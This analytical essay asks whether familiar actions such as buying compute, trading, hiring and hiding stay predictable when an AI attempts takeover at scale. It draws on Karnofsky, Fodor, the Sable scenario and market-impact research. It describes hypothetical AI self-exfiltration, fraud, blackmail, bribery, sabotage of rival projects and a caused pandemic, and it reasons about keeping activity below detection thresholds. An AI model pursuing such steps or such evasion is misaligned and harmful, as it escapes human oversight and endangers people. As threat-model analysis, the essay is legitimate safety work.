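# Whether familiar actions become unpredictable at the scale of an AI takeover

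## What changes when a familiar action grows

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse. Nobody has seen one, so writers who try to show how it could happen build their scenarios largely from things people have seen many times. In these scenarios, an AI earns money, rents computers, hires or bribes people, and breaks into networks until it is stronger than anyone who might stop it. These are familiar actions, meaning kinds of action whose results people know well at their usual scale.

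A firm that rents ten servers learns a good deal about renting eleven and something about renting a thousand, but it is much less clear what it learns about renting a tenth of all the servers in the world. Economists, engineers, sociologists and political scientists have each studied some version of this problem, usually without AI in mind. For takeover scenarios, the question is whether familiar actions change so much as they grow that a plan made of them becomes unreliable. The people who debate AI takeover have mostly argued about a related question, whether such a plan could work at all, but their dispute is still the best place to start.

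### Karnofsky's numbers and Fodor's objections

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on his blog that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he meant literally killing, enslaving or forcibly containing people. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that the AI would have abilities far beyond any human's. Karnofsky does not reject their arguments, but he thinks the danger does not depend on them.

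How many is enough? Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 somebody trains an AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer at home. Training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. If the owner then turns the training hardware over to running copies, it supplies

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. It is also only the start, on Karnofsky's account. The copies can earn money and rent more hardware, and they can do research on running more copies on the same hardware. He thinks that they could end up with an economy of their own at least as big as the human one, though he admits that it is hard to say how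 fast they could make money by trading or develop new technology.

Humans could still switch off the servers, so the AIs need somewhere safe, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies, by threats or by honest promises, to rent property and servers in their own names. Or they might stay on a company's machines and fake signs of doing its work. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people keep human-level AI scarce. In that world, a single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find a few human helpers, and grow from there. To an outsider, this might look like some people renting servers for a trading business.

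People already do almost everything on this list. What nobody has done is any of it in such quantities.

In August 2022, James Fodor, a student and organiser in the effective altruism movement, posted a reply called *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* on the movement's online forum. He criticised Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky for passing over practical questions. For example, an AI that relies on money is exposed to governments, which can freeze assets and block transfers. If the AI avoids this by holding its own territory, it faces blockade and sanctions instead. Fodor compares the AI to Vladimir Putin, who has trouble getting his way in Russia and neighbouring countries despite having power that an AI would struggle to match.

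Large projects also need factories, materials and time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Fodor does not believe that a crew recruited online by an AI could build a factory for a novel weapon in a few months, however clever the AI, because much of the know-how comes only from doing the work and testing the results. He is also sceptical about how much AI could speed up research. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but he sees no obvious matching acceleration in science. If so, millions of artificial researchers might contribute less than Karnofsky expects.

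Napoleon and Genghis Khan owed their power mainly to leadership. Great numbers of people followed them because of their personal presence and record of victories. An AI would have text and video instead. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on that person.

This last objection looks weaker than it did in 2022. One reader answered Fodor at the time that many people in history had ruled through someone else, but conceded that some of them lost everything when that person stopped listening. More recent cases show that software can move people without a body or medals. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares describe the many users who demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew it, and the hundreds of people who showed up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because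 a language model had announced it. Neither system was trying to gain followers. Still, getting a few hundred people onto a street for an evening is far easier than commanding an organisation for years, which is the task Fodor had in mind.

### What copying answers

The website accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. One question they answer there, close to Fodor's, is whether AI would need to *grow into a whole civilization* before it could be dangerous. They reply that the idea makes sense for humans, who take decades to raise and train. Once an AI has reached a given level of skill, its owner can copy it, fully trained, onto as many computers as are available, so an AI population could grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. They estimate that about 200,000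 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, which they liken to a small nation, though they put little weight on the comparison because an instance is not much like a person.

One argument is that an AI would not need to build its own factories or supply chain while it could use ours. It could run on existing computers, have existing robots build better ones, and order DNA from existing laboratories.

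An AI that can copy itself no longer faces a shortage of skilled and willing workers. That is a serious gain, but copying doesn't unfreeze a bank account. Using other people's factories saves the years it takes to build one, but only as long as the owners consent or fail to notice. Copies can also spread only to "as many computers as are available", and someone has to obtain those computers. Knowing that an AI can copy itself helps us estimate how fast it can grow, but gives us very little basis for predicting how everyone else will behave when it does.

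The central story of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide, shows familiar actions growing in scale. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and tests it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the processors that run such systems. After its release to business customers, Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that define the model, and obtains 2,000 GPUs through some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted server capacity. Over the next two months, its copies take freelance jobs using AI-generated video as a front, befriend lonely people, try to influence lobbyists and bribe researchers. Three months later, Sable is sabotaging rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic, during which humans give a version of Sable every GPU in the world because they need it to design cures.

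Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. They think it just as plausible that an AI told to improve itself would leap straight to superintelligence. The slow version is more useful here because, unlike a sudden leap, it consists of steps with a track record at small scale, so one can ask whether that record still holds at large scale.

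In the Sable story, scale mostly surprises the humans. The video channel AI in Context quotes the relevant passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, and nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what it will be able to do. Galvanic has checked its safety measures against earlier models, but the alarm fails to go off on this larger one. Sable cannot safely redesign itself or reach some military laboratories on isolated networks, but its buying, hiring and bribing go more or less as it intends. The story does account for size attracting notice, since Sable leaves a famous mathematical problem unsolved to avoid drawing attention. But it gives no reason why scale should surprise the humans so much more than it surprises Sable.

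Their general reply is that details like these don't matter. A person playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that he will lose. That is right about Stockfish but less helpful for a takeover, because the rules of chess stay the same however many games Stockfish has won. Besides, the reliability of a takeover plan depends on what the AI can predict about the world, not on what we can predict about the AI.

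A competent planner would foresee most of the obstacles Fodor raises. If carriers take ten years to build, an AI can allow ten years or choose a plan that doesn't need them. If governments freeze assets, it can expect that and spread its assets around. Foreseeable obstacles make a takeover harder, perhaps too hard, but they don't make a takeover plan unreliable. A plan is unreliable only if the large action turns out differently from what the planner had good reason to expect.

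### Nonlinear, unpredictable, unprecedented

When people say that a plan won't scale, they may mean that its effect is nonlinear, so that doubling the action does not double the result. They may instead mean that the effect is unpredictable, so that the actor cannot work it out beforehand with useful accuracy, or that the action is unprecedented, in that nobody has done it at that size. Unpredictability does not follow from nonlinearity or from a lack of precedent, though the three are easy to confuse.

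Start with the square-cube law, which Galileo published in 1638. Multiply every length of an animal by a factor k and keep its shape and materials the same. The cross-section of its leg bones grows as k², since area is length times length. Its weight grows with its volume, as k³. The load on each square centimetre of bone is the weight divided by the cross-section, so it grows as

k³ ÷ k² = k.

An animal scaled up to ten times its height weighs a thousand times as much, but its bones have only a hundred times the cross-sectional area, so each square centimetre of bone carries ten times the load. If bone breaks at eight times the ordinary load, the animal collapses when it reaches eight times its original height.

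That last figure is a threshold, a size at which the response changes abruptly. The effect is nonlinear and ends in disaster, but anyone who has measured the small animal and tested a piece of its bone can calculate it in advance. They can also calculate the remedy. To keep the load steady, the cross-section of the legs must grow as fast as the weight, so their thickness must grow as k to the power 1.5. At ten times the height, the legs need to be about 32 times as thick, whereas simple enlargement would make them only ten times as thick. Elephants, with their thick legs, are a familiar example. A nonlinear effect can therefore be both predictable and already known.

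An action can be unpredictable even when it is familiar and its effect grows in proportion to its size. People have tossed coins for thousands of years, and a gambler who doubles his stake on a toss doubles what he stands to win or lose, but nobody can say how the next coin will land.

Loading a ship with more cargo than any ship has ever carried would be unprecedented, but the effect would still be linear and predictable. Each additional tonne of cargo displaces one more tonne of water, as it does on smaller ships, so the builder can mark the waterline on the hull before loading begins.

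The more interesting case is a new aircraft. Here the action is unprecedented and the effects are nonlinear, and engineers predict them anyway. They put a small model in a wind tunnel and measure the drag, the force with which the air holds it back. Drag does not grow in proportion to speed or to length, so the raw number is of little use for the full-size machine. Engineers convert it into a drag coefficient by dividing out the density of the air, ρ, the square of the speed, v, and the frontal area, A:

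C = D ÷ (½ρv²A).

For a given shape, this coefficient depends mainly on two ratios. One is the Reynolds number, ρvL/μ, where L is the length of the object and μ is the viscosity (roughly, the stickiness) of the air. The other is the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. If the model and the aircraft have the same shape and the same two ratios, they have the same drag coefficient, so the engineer can compute the aircraft's drag before it is built.

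Matching the Reynolds number and the Mach number at the same time takes some work. A one-tenth scale model cuts the length in the Reynolds number by a factor of ten, so something else has to make up for it. Engineers compress or chill the air in the tunnel to make it denser. They can't raise the speed instead, because a model of an airliner that cruises at 0.8 times the speed of sound would need testing at eight times the speed of sound, and the Mach numbers would no longer match.

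Engineers who don't match the ratios may be lucky, or they may meet a regime change, which is a shift to conditions in which the rule learned at smaller sizes no longer holds. For example, the drag coefficient of a smooth ball stays near 0.5 over a wide range of Reynolds numbers. At a few hundred thousand, the thin layer of air along the ball's surface turns turbulent, and the coefficient drops to less than half of that. Someone who had tested only small, slow balls would have had no warning of this in the data, and would have overestimated the drag of a big, fast ball by a factor of two or more. Once somebody has taken measurements on both sides of the threshold, engineers can look up the drop.

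Wind tunnels work because physicists know which ratios matter and because air doesn't react to people's plans. Both are less true of human societies, and how far anyone can predict a society's responses is a hard question. Showing that a takeover would have disproportionate effects, or that one has never happened, doesn't settle whether those effects are predictable.

The dispute over takeover looks less direct once the three claims are separated. Karnofsky insists that the situation would be unprecedented, and treats this as a reason for alarm. Fodor's remark about academic articles is a claim about nonlinearity, that a hundred times the input did not bring a hundred times the progress. If he is right, an AI that has read the same figures can lower its expectations for its own research plans accordingly. Neither writer has shown whether the results of familiar actions stay predictable at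 the scale of a takeover.

### Why the share matters more than the amount

The wind tunnel also shows that absolute size is often the wrong measure. Air flows around a model a tenth of the aircraft's length just as it flows around the real aircraft if the air in the tunnel is ten times as dense. For most actions in takeover scenarios, the corresponding ratio is relative scale, meaning the size of an action as a share of the system it acts on, such as an order as a share of a day's trading.

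A billion dollars is about 0.001 percent of world output, which was near 100 trillion dollars in 2021. Spending that much would barely be noticeable if it were spread thinly over the world economy. If it were all spent in one month on a component with worldwide sales of two billion dollars a year, it would be six times the normal monthly trade. Someone who had seen only the first kind of spending could infer little about the second.

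Sable's 2,000 stolen GPUs are 1 percent of what Galvanic used for a single overnight test, and a far smaller fraction of the world's total. A theft that small could believably pass for ordinary crime or waste. By the end of the story Sable has all of the world's GPUs, but it doesn't buy or steal the rest. Humans hand them over in an emergency. This may be a tacit admission that the methods Sable used to get the first 2,000 would not have worked for the rest.

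Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would equal 6 percent of the working-age population, but they would be concentrated in jobs that can be done at a screen, because they have no hands. Karnofsky mentions quantitative trading, the use of mathematical models to buy and sell in financial markets, as one way for them to get rich. If even one copy in ten took it up, there would be 30 million new traders, many times more than have ever worked in the field. These traders profit from mispricings that others have missed, so the first copy's earnings are poor evidence of what the thirty-millionth would earn.

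Buying the hardware also changes with scale. At one dollar for 10^17 operations, a rough price for 2021, the 10^30 operations in Karnofsky's example would have cost ten trillion dollars, or a tenth of that year's world output. He sets his scenario around 2036, when hardware should be much cheaper. The example still shows how a calculation can start with one company's computers and end, without any visible jump, with a purchase on the scale of a whole economy.

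Choosing the right denominator takes judgment. An order that is tiny relative to a year's trading can be enormous relative to an hour's, and a payroll that is negligible in a capital city can dominate a small town's economy. The right denominator can also change over time. If AI makes the whole economy grow, a given purchase becomes a smaller share of it. A claim that an AI would need "only" so many dollars, servers or people shows scale only if it includes the total they are a share of and the period it covers.

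### From price taker to price maker

Economists call a buyer or seller who is too small to affect the market price a price taker. Someone buying a loaf of bread is a price taker. As a buyer's or seller's share of the market rises, they can become a price maker, which means they are large enough for their actions to affect the price. A government that buys up a country's wheat harvest is a price maker, even if it doesn't intend to change the price.

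The difference shows up in the arithmetic. A price taker who buys a quantity q at a price p pays p × q, and twice the quantity costs twice as much. For a price maker the price is itself a function of the quantity, p(q), so the bill is q × p(q). The cost of one further unit is then

p(q) + q × p′(q),

where p′(q) is the amount by which that unit pushes up the price. The buyer pays for the unit itself, and on top of that he pays a little more for all the others. Take an invented market in which the price rises by 1 percent for every 1 percent of the supply that someone buys, and in which the buyer pays a single price for everything. Buying 1 percent of the supply costs 1 percent more than the old price would suggest. Buying half of it costs 50 percent more, and by then each further unit adds twice the old price to the bill. Traders call such price movements market impact, and real ones follow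 less convenient formulas.

The distinction between takers and makers applies well beyond prices. A taker can treat the world as fixed, so he can try something, see what happens, and count on the same result next time. A maker's own action helps determine the result, so past results are no longer a safe guide to future ones. A gang that burgles every street will change how the city is policed, which a single burglar can treat as fixed. Similarly, a company that wants to hire the whole town can't take the local wage as given, as a single job applicant can.

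The two examples differ in whether anyone has to recognize what is happening before a response begins, which matters for takeover. When a company hires heavily, wages go up even if no one knows who is hiring or why, because each worker and rival employer simply reacts to offers. The police change their methods only after somebody has noticed the burglaries and connected them. Secrecy can therefore delay a response like that of the police, sometimes for a long time, but it does little to delay one like the rise in wages.

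An AI with many copies can easily overlook that it has gone from price taker to price maker. Imagine that each of 200,000 instances of an AI rents one server. Each order is too small to affect the price, but the instances share their training and perhaps their purpose, so if one of them sees a reason to rent a server today, the others probably see it too. The market then receives orders for 200,000 servers. An AI that had only watched one instance rent a server would not have seen the effect of that many orders. To predict that effect, it has to add up the orders from all its copies and compare the total with the supply. A group that coordinates as well as Karnofsky assumes could do this, but a group whose members avoid contact with each other in order to hide would find it harder.

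### Five sources of change

Growth changes a familiar action in five main ways. A large buyer or seller moves prices. A large user may exhaust the supply, and then can't get more at any price until someone builds more. A large activity becomes visible, either because it stands out from ordinary variation or because it reaches a size at which the law requires someone to report it. Members of a large organisation spend more of their effort coordinating with one another. A large actor provokes governments, rivals or the public to change rules, enforcement or alliances in response.

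Each of these five effects can help the actor as well as hurt it. A buyer who drives up the price of computing hardware pays more for the next machine, but the machines it already owns are now worth more. A buyer who takes the last of the supply can get no more, but neither can its competitors. Visibility attracts recruits as well as investigators; users could campaign for ChatGPT-4o only because they knew about it. A larger organisation has more meetings and misunderstandings, but its members can specialise. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that Sable benefits on balance from size, since more machines make it think better.

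Growth can also make a group of AIs either more or less likely to be attacked. A government that discovers a small, hostile group on a rented server farm will presumably shut it down. Karnofsky imagines an AI headquarters with enough allies and destructive power that humans hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. If he is right, the group would be most at risk once it is large enough to be noticed but still too small to deter an attack.

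## Buying at scale: market prices and the supply of compute

An AI that buys enough to move prices needs to know how far they will move. Economists have no general formula for most goods, but they have a fairly good one for financial markets, because exchanges record every trade and large investors badly want to know what their own orders cost them. These markets also matter to takeover scenarios because trading is one of the ways Karnofsky's AIs could get rich.

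### The square-root law

Suppose someone buys a quantity Q of a company's shares on a day when the whole market trades a quantity V of them. On average, the purchase raises the price by

price impact = c × σ × √(Q ÷ V).

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, roughly how much its price normally moves in a day, and c is a constant that researchers estimate from trading records, usually at between one half and one. A sale lowers the price by the same amount. Traders call this the square-root law.

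If c = 0.7 and volatility is 2 percent, an order for 0.1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by 0.7 × 2% × √0.001, or about 0.04 percent. An order a hundred times as large, for 10 percent of the day's volume, moves it by about 0.44 percent, which is only ten times as much.

The total cost of price impact grows faster than the size of the order. Large investors split an order into small pieces, and the price climbs along a square-root curve as they buy, so the average extra price they pay is two-thirds of the final rise. If $1 billion of the shares trades in a day, impact costs the buyer about $295 on a $1 million order and about $295,000 on a $100 million order. A hundredfold increase in size raises the total impact cost a thousandfold, because that cost is size multiplied by impact and so grows as order size Q to the power 1.5.

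The cost has risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent of the money spent. That is tolerable for someone who wants to own the shares, but not for someone who trades on small mispricings. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the share will rise by 0.1 percent for reasons unrelated to its own orders. Ignoring the cost of selling again, it earns most if it stops buying when its own impact reaches 0.1 percent, which happens at about half a percent of the day's volume, or $5.1 million. The predicted rise is then worth $5,100 and impact costs $3,400, which leaves $1,700. If the AI buys four times as much, it gains $20,400 but pays $27,200 in impact, so it loses money even though its prediction was correct.

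So scale can turn a good trade into a bad one. If the law holds, though, the AI could have calculated before placing the order how much less profitable the trade would be than a small trial suggested.

### How good is the evidence?

Researchers test the law by finding which power of Q ÷ V best fits the data. Impact would grow in proportion to the size of the order if the exponent were 1, and with its square root if the exponent were 0.5. *Market Impact* (Said, 2022) lists nine studies of shares, futures, options and bitcoin that found exponents between 0.4 and 0.6.

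The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used eight years of records from the operator of the Tokyo stock exchange. The records let them follow each trading account. They treated consecutive orders by the same trader in the same direction as parts of one large order, and measured the exponent for every stock with enough trading. The average over 2,299 measurements was 0.489. They then applied the same method to a simulated market in which the exponent was exactly 0.5. The average was again 0.489, with nearly as much spread, so the small shortfall seems to come from the method. The average across 1,293 active traders, measured individually, was also close to 0.5.

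Vasaikar's *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) is a more modest American test. It uses the public record of Apple shares on the Nasdaq exchange over 178 trading days, from December 2024 to August 2025. The record doesn't show who placed each order, so he had to guess which trades belonged together. He cut each day into 30-second slices, marked each as mostly buying or mostly selling, and joined consecutive slices of the same kind into runs. The first twenty days yielded 1,012 runs. With the exponent fixed at a half, he estimated c at 0.69, and the estimate stayed between 0.63 and 0.77 when he changed the length of the slices and the rules for joining them. Weekly estimates ranged more widely, from 0.63 to 1.01.

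Vasaikar admits that a run may mix orders from several traders, which inflates c, and he offers 0.34 as a corrected value. That value would halve both price movements in the example above. People may also buy because the price is rising, in which case a run of buying coincides with a rise it did not cause. The orders on his fitted curve cover a narrow range, between about 0.14 and 0.7 percent of a day's volume, judging by the average impacts he reports. The study is a useful check by one independent researcher on one stock, but it does not show what happens when someone tries to buy a tenth of Apple.

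All of these results are averages, and the effect of an individual order on the price is much harder to predict. Even the order for 10 percent of the day's volume moves the price by less than a quarter of the share's ordinary daily movement. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) examined 7.7 million large orders that American institutions placed between 2007 and 2010. Its best formula for the combined impact of a day's orders explained about a third of one percent of the variation in daily price movements. An AI can rely on the average if it trades thousands of times, but not if it needs a particular purchase to go through at a particular price.

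### Where the law stops

Bucci and colleagues also found that the law fits well for orders between about 0.1 and 10 percent of a day's volume. Between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, impact is closer to proportional to order size, and for still smaller orders it levels off at a small positive value instead of falling to zero.

They explain the behaviour of small orders by the other orders placed at the same time. Investors often act on the same news, so a small buyer is likely to be buying alongside bigger ones. The market responds to the total, whoever places the orders. If others are buying a quantity M at the same time, the price moves with √(Q + M), which barely depends on Q when Q is small compared with M. The same applies to copies of an AI that trade alike. If a hundred of them each buy 0.1 percent of the day's volume, each sees the price move by 0.44 percent, rather than the 0.04 percent it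 would have caused alone.

Above 10 percent of the day's volume, the measured impact stops growing and may even fall. Bucci and colleagues suspect that traders place their largest orders when the price is moving in their favour, for example by buying more when it dips, which would make the measured impact of these orders too low. They leave these orders out of their analysis, having already removed orders that made up more than 30 percent of trading while they were being carried out. We therefore have good measurements only for orders of the size that careful investors choose.

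According to the square-root law, the speed of buying hardly matters, so patience would do little to keep a large buyer inside the well-measured range. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, point out that an order has essentially the same impact whether the buyer accounts for 0.1 percent or 1 percent of trading while the order lasts. But on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, orders for the same fraction of the volume had different impacts depending on how fast and for how long the traders bought, and *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) concludes that no single square-root law fits its sample.

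Buying slowly also helps only up to a point. In *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2022), Bouchaud estimates that a typical listed company is worth about 200 times the daily trading in its shares. Ten percent of the company therefore equals 20 days of trading, and a buyer who never takes more than 10 percent of a day's volume needs 200 trading days, or most of a year, to acquire it. But Bouchaud argues that the square-root rule describes a temporary response, which lasts only while other investors remember the old price and are ready to sell near it. He guesses that this lasts between a few days and a few weeks. After that, most of the rise from a finished order has faded, and the part that remains is proportional to the amount bought.

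So someone who wants a tenth of a company must either buy faster than the well-measured range or keep buying for longer than the square-root law should hold. With the same c and volatility as before, that law gives a price rise of 6.3 percent for the whole purchase. If the price instead rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent of the company bought, which is about what Bouchaud expects in the long run, the rise is 10 percent. For a stake of 1 percent, the square-root law gives the larger rise, 2 percent rather than 1 percent.

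### Why a square root?

If economists understood why the law holds, they could say more about where it fails. One explanation starts from orders that nobody has placed yet. Many investors would sell at some price above today's but keep this to themselves. Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2018), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, argue that very few of them are willing to sell just above the current price, because the price wanders up and down all the time and anyone who had an offer there has already sold. Further away, offers have had time to pile up. If the number of shares on offer at a distance x from the current price is b × x, a buyer who pushes the price up by Δ collects every share in between,

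Q = ½ × b × Δ²,

so that Δ = √(2Q ÷ b). In their model b is proportional to V ÷ σ², which produces the full law.

This argument is elegant, but its inventors call the last step naive, because the price moves much further for other reasons during a purchase than the purchase itself moves it. Bouchaud and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the theory, raise a more serious objection. The measurements come from cases where the buyer accounts for only a small part of trading. In those cases, the mathematical version of the theory predicts that buying ten times as slowly cuts the impact to about a third, an effect that traders would have noticed.

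Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (June 2026) offers a different explanation. Competition among traders removes predictable patterns from prices, so prices move like a random walk. Someone who takes n random steps typically ends up √n steps from the starting point. If each trade in a large order adds one such step, an order with a hundred times as many trades typically moves the price ten times as far.

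A buyer pushes the price up on average, but a random walker who typically ends up ten steps away is equally likely to be on either side, so his average position is where he began. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that typical distance can explain average impact only if the market somehow detects that a particular trader has started a large order, which is very hard when orders are anonymous. Bonart is thinking of traders who buy and sell in a steady stream that the market can learn to recognise. On that account, an isolated order, placed long after the trader's last one, should not follow the law. Bouchaud and colleagues believe that trading records from their own firm, the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, contradict this prediction, though they say they need to look again.

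As of October 2026, the law is well measured for small orders, but researchers have not agreed on why it holds. Theories that give the same prediction for an order of 1 percent of a day's trading may give different predictions for an order of ten days' trading, and an AI can't determine from the existing data which theory to use.

### Buying the whole market

A dollar spent on shares across the whole market raises their total value more than a dollar spent on the shares of one company. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that investing one dollar in the American stock market raises its total value by about five dollars, compared with about one dollar for a single company. The total rises by more than the buyer spends because the shares that other investors already hold are also worth more.

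Suppose, for example, that one fund owns all the shares in a country, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and that its rules require it to keep 80 percent of its money in shares. An investor gives it another $1 of bonds. The fund tries to exchange 80 cents of them for shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so it keeps bidding up the price until its shares are worth $84, four times its $21 of bonds. Trying to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised the total value of shares by $4, five times the amount the fund tried to spend.

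Real investors are less rigid, but many funds do have rules of this kind. The example also shows why buying the whole market is different from buying one company's shares. Someone who owns shares in one carmaker will readily sell them and buy another carmaker's if the price is right. A buyer of the whole market has to find people willing to give up shares altogether. There are fewer of them, and a trial purchase of one company's shares gives little idea of how few.

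The five-dollar effect is hard to measure because prices and purchases affect each other. Gabaix and Koijen therefore look for purchases that big investors make for reasons of their own and then see how prices respond. They find that when share prices rise by 5 percent, investors want to hold only 1 percent less. In the traditional view, investors would want to hold about 100 percent less. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) applies a modified method to the same data and finds that the same rise reduces the amount investors want to hold by only a quarter of a percent.

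If an AI were about to put $100 billion into American shares, simply inverting each response would give a forecast rise in the market's total value of about $5 billion on the traditional view, $500 billion on Gabaix and Koijen's estimate and $2 trillion on the later one. Both studies of actual purchases are evidence against the traditional view, but their forecasts still differ by a factor of four. For an order of 1 percent of one day's trading in one company, by contrast, forecasts using the estimates of c from Tokyo and from Apple would be within a factor of about two and a half of each other, even with the lowest of Vasaikar's values.

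Investors have badly underestimated how much trades move prices before. According to Bouchaud, people in the 1980s assumed that trading 2 percent of a day's volume might move a price by 0.01 percent. With the values used above, the square-root law gives 0.2 percent, twenty times as much. At the time, many funds followed a strategy that required them to sell shares whenever the market fell. Each could regard its own sales as negligible, but in October 1987 they all had to sell together, and Bouchaud blames these sales for that month's crash. Others give more weight to other causes.

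### The London Whale

So far, the market's response to an order has not depended on who placed it, but it does when a position becomes so large that other traders know whose it is.

In early 2012, the investment office of the bank JPMorgan Chase had an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default on their debts. Traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who ran the position, the London Whale. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Misled Investors, Dodged Regulators, Senate Report Says* gives some figures from a later Senate subcommittee investigation. The net amount that the contracts covered more than tripled, from $51 billion in late 2011 to $157 billion. Newspapers reported on the trades in early April 2012. On April 10, the first trading day after the reports, the portfolio lost $415 million, and the bank eventually lost billions on it.

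A position like this is hard to sell. Someone with a small position can sell it at about the market price, but if the holder of a very large one starts to sell, the price falls on everything they have left. Other traders who know about the position can anticipate this and sell first, or refuse to buy except at a discount.

The case shows how much a trader can lose by extrapolating from the price of small trades. Iksil could add a billion dollars of contracts without much trouble, but he couldn't get rid of 157 billion. The square-root law would have helped him little, because researchers estimate it from orders whose size and owner other traders mostly don't know. Still, one bad day after a newspaper story doesn't prove that the story caused the loss, and the bets could have gone wrong at any size.

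An AI could foresee this and keep its positions small or well hidden, but it would then give up part of what it wanted scale for. It would also have to guess when other traders will recognise it, which it can't learn from measurements of past prices. An exchange also changed its rules against the Hunt brothers, who bought up much of the world's silver in 1979 and 1980.

### Compute is harder to buy than shares

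Shares already exist, so a large buyer can find somebody who will sell at a high enough price. But the supply of computing power, or compute, in any given month is limited to the machines the world already has and those that factories produce that month. A new memory chip factory takes years to build.

Suppose that supply is fixed for the time being and a new buyer takes a share s of it. Everyone else must make do with the remaining 1 − s, and the price has to rise until they want no more than that. If a price increase of 1 percent makes them buy e percent less, the new price is

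old price × (1 − s)^(−1/e).

Economists call e the elasticity of demand. It is low when buyers have no good substitute, as when a data center needs memory for processors it has already paid for. The table gives the price increase for two invented values of e.

| Share of supply that the new buyer takes | Price increase if e = 0.5 | Price increase if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |
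| 10 percent | 23 percent | 52 percent |
| 40 percent | 178 percent | 672 percent |

In this simple market, each further purchase moves the price more than the last. An AI that had learned about price impact by trading shares would expect the opposite, because under the square-root law each further purchase moves the price less.

The gap between the two columns also widens as the purchase grows. If a planner believes that e is 0.5 when it is really 0.25, buying 1 percent of the supply costs only 2 percent more than expected. At 40 percent, the same mistake means paying nearly eight times the old price instead of less than three times. Small purchases can't easily reveal the mistake, since the price of memory moves by more than 2 percent for many other reasons. In this respect, growth does make a plan less reliable, even though the formula stays the same.

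OpenAI recently announced purchases on this sort of scale. In October 2025, it made preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix to supply memory chips for its planned data centers. These two South Korean firms make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and the amounts under discussion were large compared with world output. Memory prices rose steeply over the next few months.

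The price rise is not a clean measure of one buyer's effect on the market. The agreements concerned future deliveries, so OpenAI had not yet taken those chips off the market when prices rose sharply. The announcement may still have pushed prices up, if it made other customers hurry to secure supplies or made sellers hold out for better offers. But prices had started to climb before October. Many companies were buying servers for AI at the same time, and manufacturers were shifting production towards the special memory that AI processors use, which left less memory for ordinary computers and phones.

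General demand explains why memory was already getting scarce, and the agreements may explain part of the price increase that followed, but we can't tell from prices alone how much each contributed. Better evidence would be a large purchase made when nobody else had a new reason to buy, like the ones Gabaix and Koijen look for among investors. The agreements are a poor substitute because they were announced in the middle of a boom. An AI that studied the episode to predict the effect of its own purchases would have the same problem, however intelligent it was.

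Nor is memory enough. A working data center needs processors, memory and electricity in fairly fixed proportions, so the amount of compute is

the smallest of (processors ÷ a, memory ÷ b, power ÷ d),

where a, b and d are the amounts of each that one unit of compute requires. A buyer who doubles the number of processors without finding more power gets nothing for the money. As the buyer grows, the scarcest item can also change. A company that rents a few servers never thinks about electricity, because the owner of the building has dealt with it. A company that wants to run hundreds of thousands of processors in one place may find that it can buy the chips within months but must wait years for the power lines and substations to supply them. Its experience of buying chips has taught it nothing about this.

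Extra money shortens such a delay only up to a point. Some companies install gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the grid, but turbine manufacturers have waiting lists too. A queue is in some ways easier to plan around than a price, because grid operators and manufacturers quote delivery dates. An AI can plan around those dates, as it could with Fodor's aircraft carriers, but it can't carry out a plan that depends on growing tenfold in a month.

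Stealing processors, as Sable did, avoids the market price, but shortages make theft harder too. Some compute stands idle when it is cheap and plentiful, and its owners may not miss it for a while, whereas during a shortage paying customers are waiting for every machine.

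## Detection as activity grows

Owners who are short of machines count them and eventually notice that some are missing. An activity's detection threshold is the size at which it is discovered, either because it stands out statistically or because the law requires a report.

### How much extra stands out

Imagine a bank that handles a million payments a day. The average payment is $500, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the payments are spread around that average, is $1,000. The daily total is about $500 million, but it varies a little. If the payments are independent of one another, large ones partly cancel out small ones, and the standard deviation of the total is only

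$1,000 × √1,000,000 = $1 million.

On about 95 days in 100, the total is within two standard deviations, or $2 million, of its average. If somebody passes an extra $2 million through the bank in one day, the total rises by only 0.4 percent, but that is enough to make an analyst look more closely.

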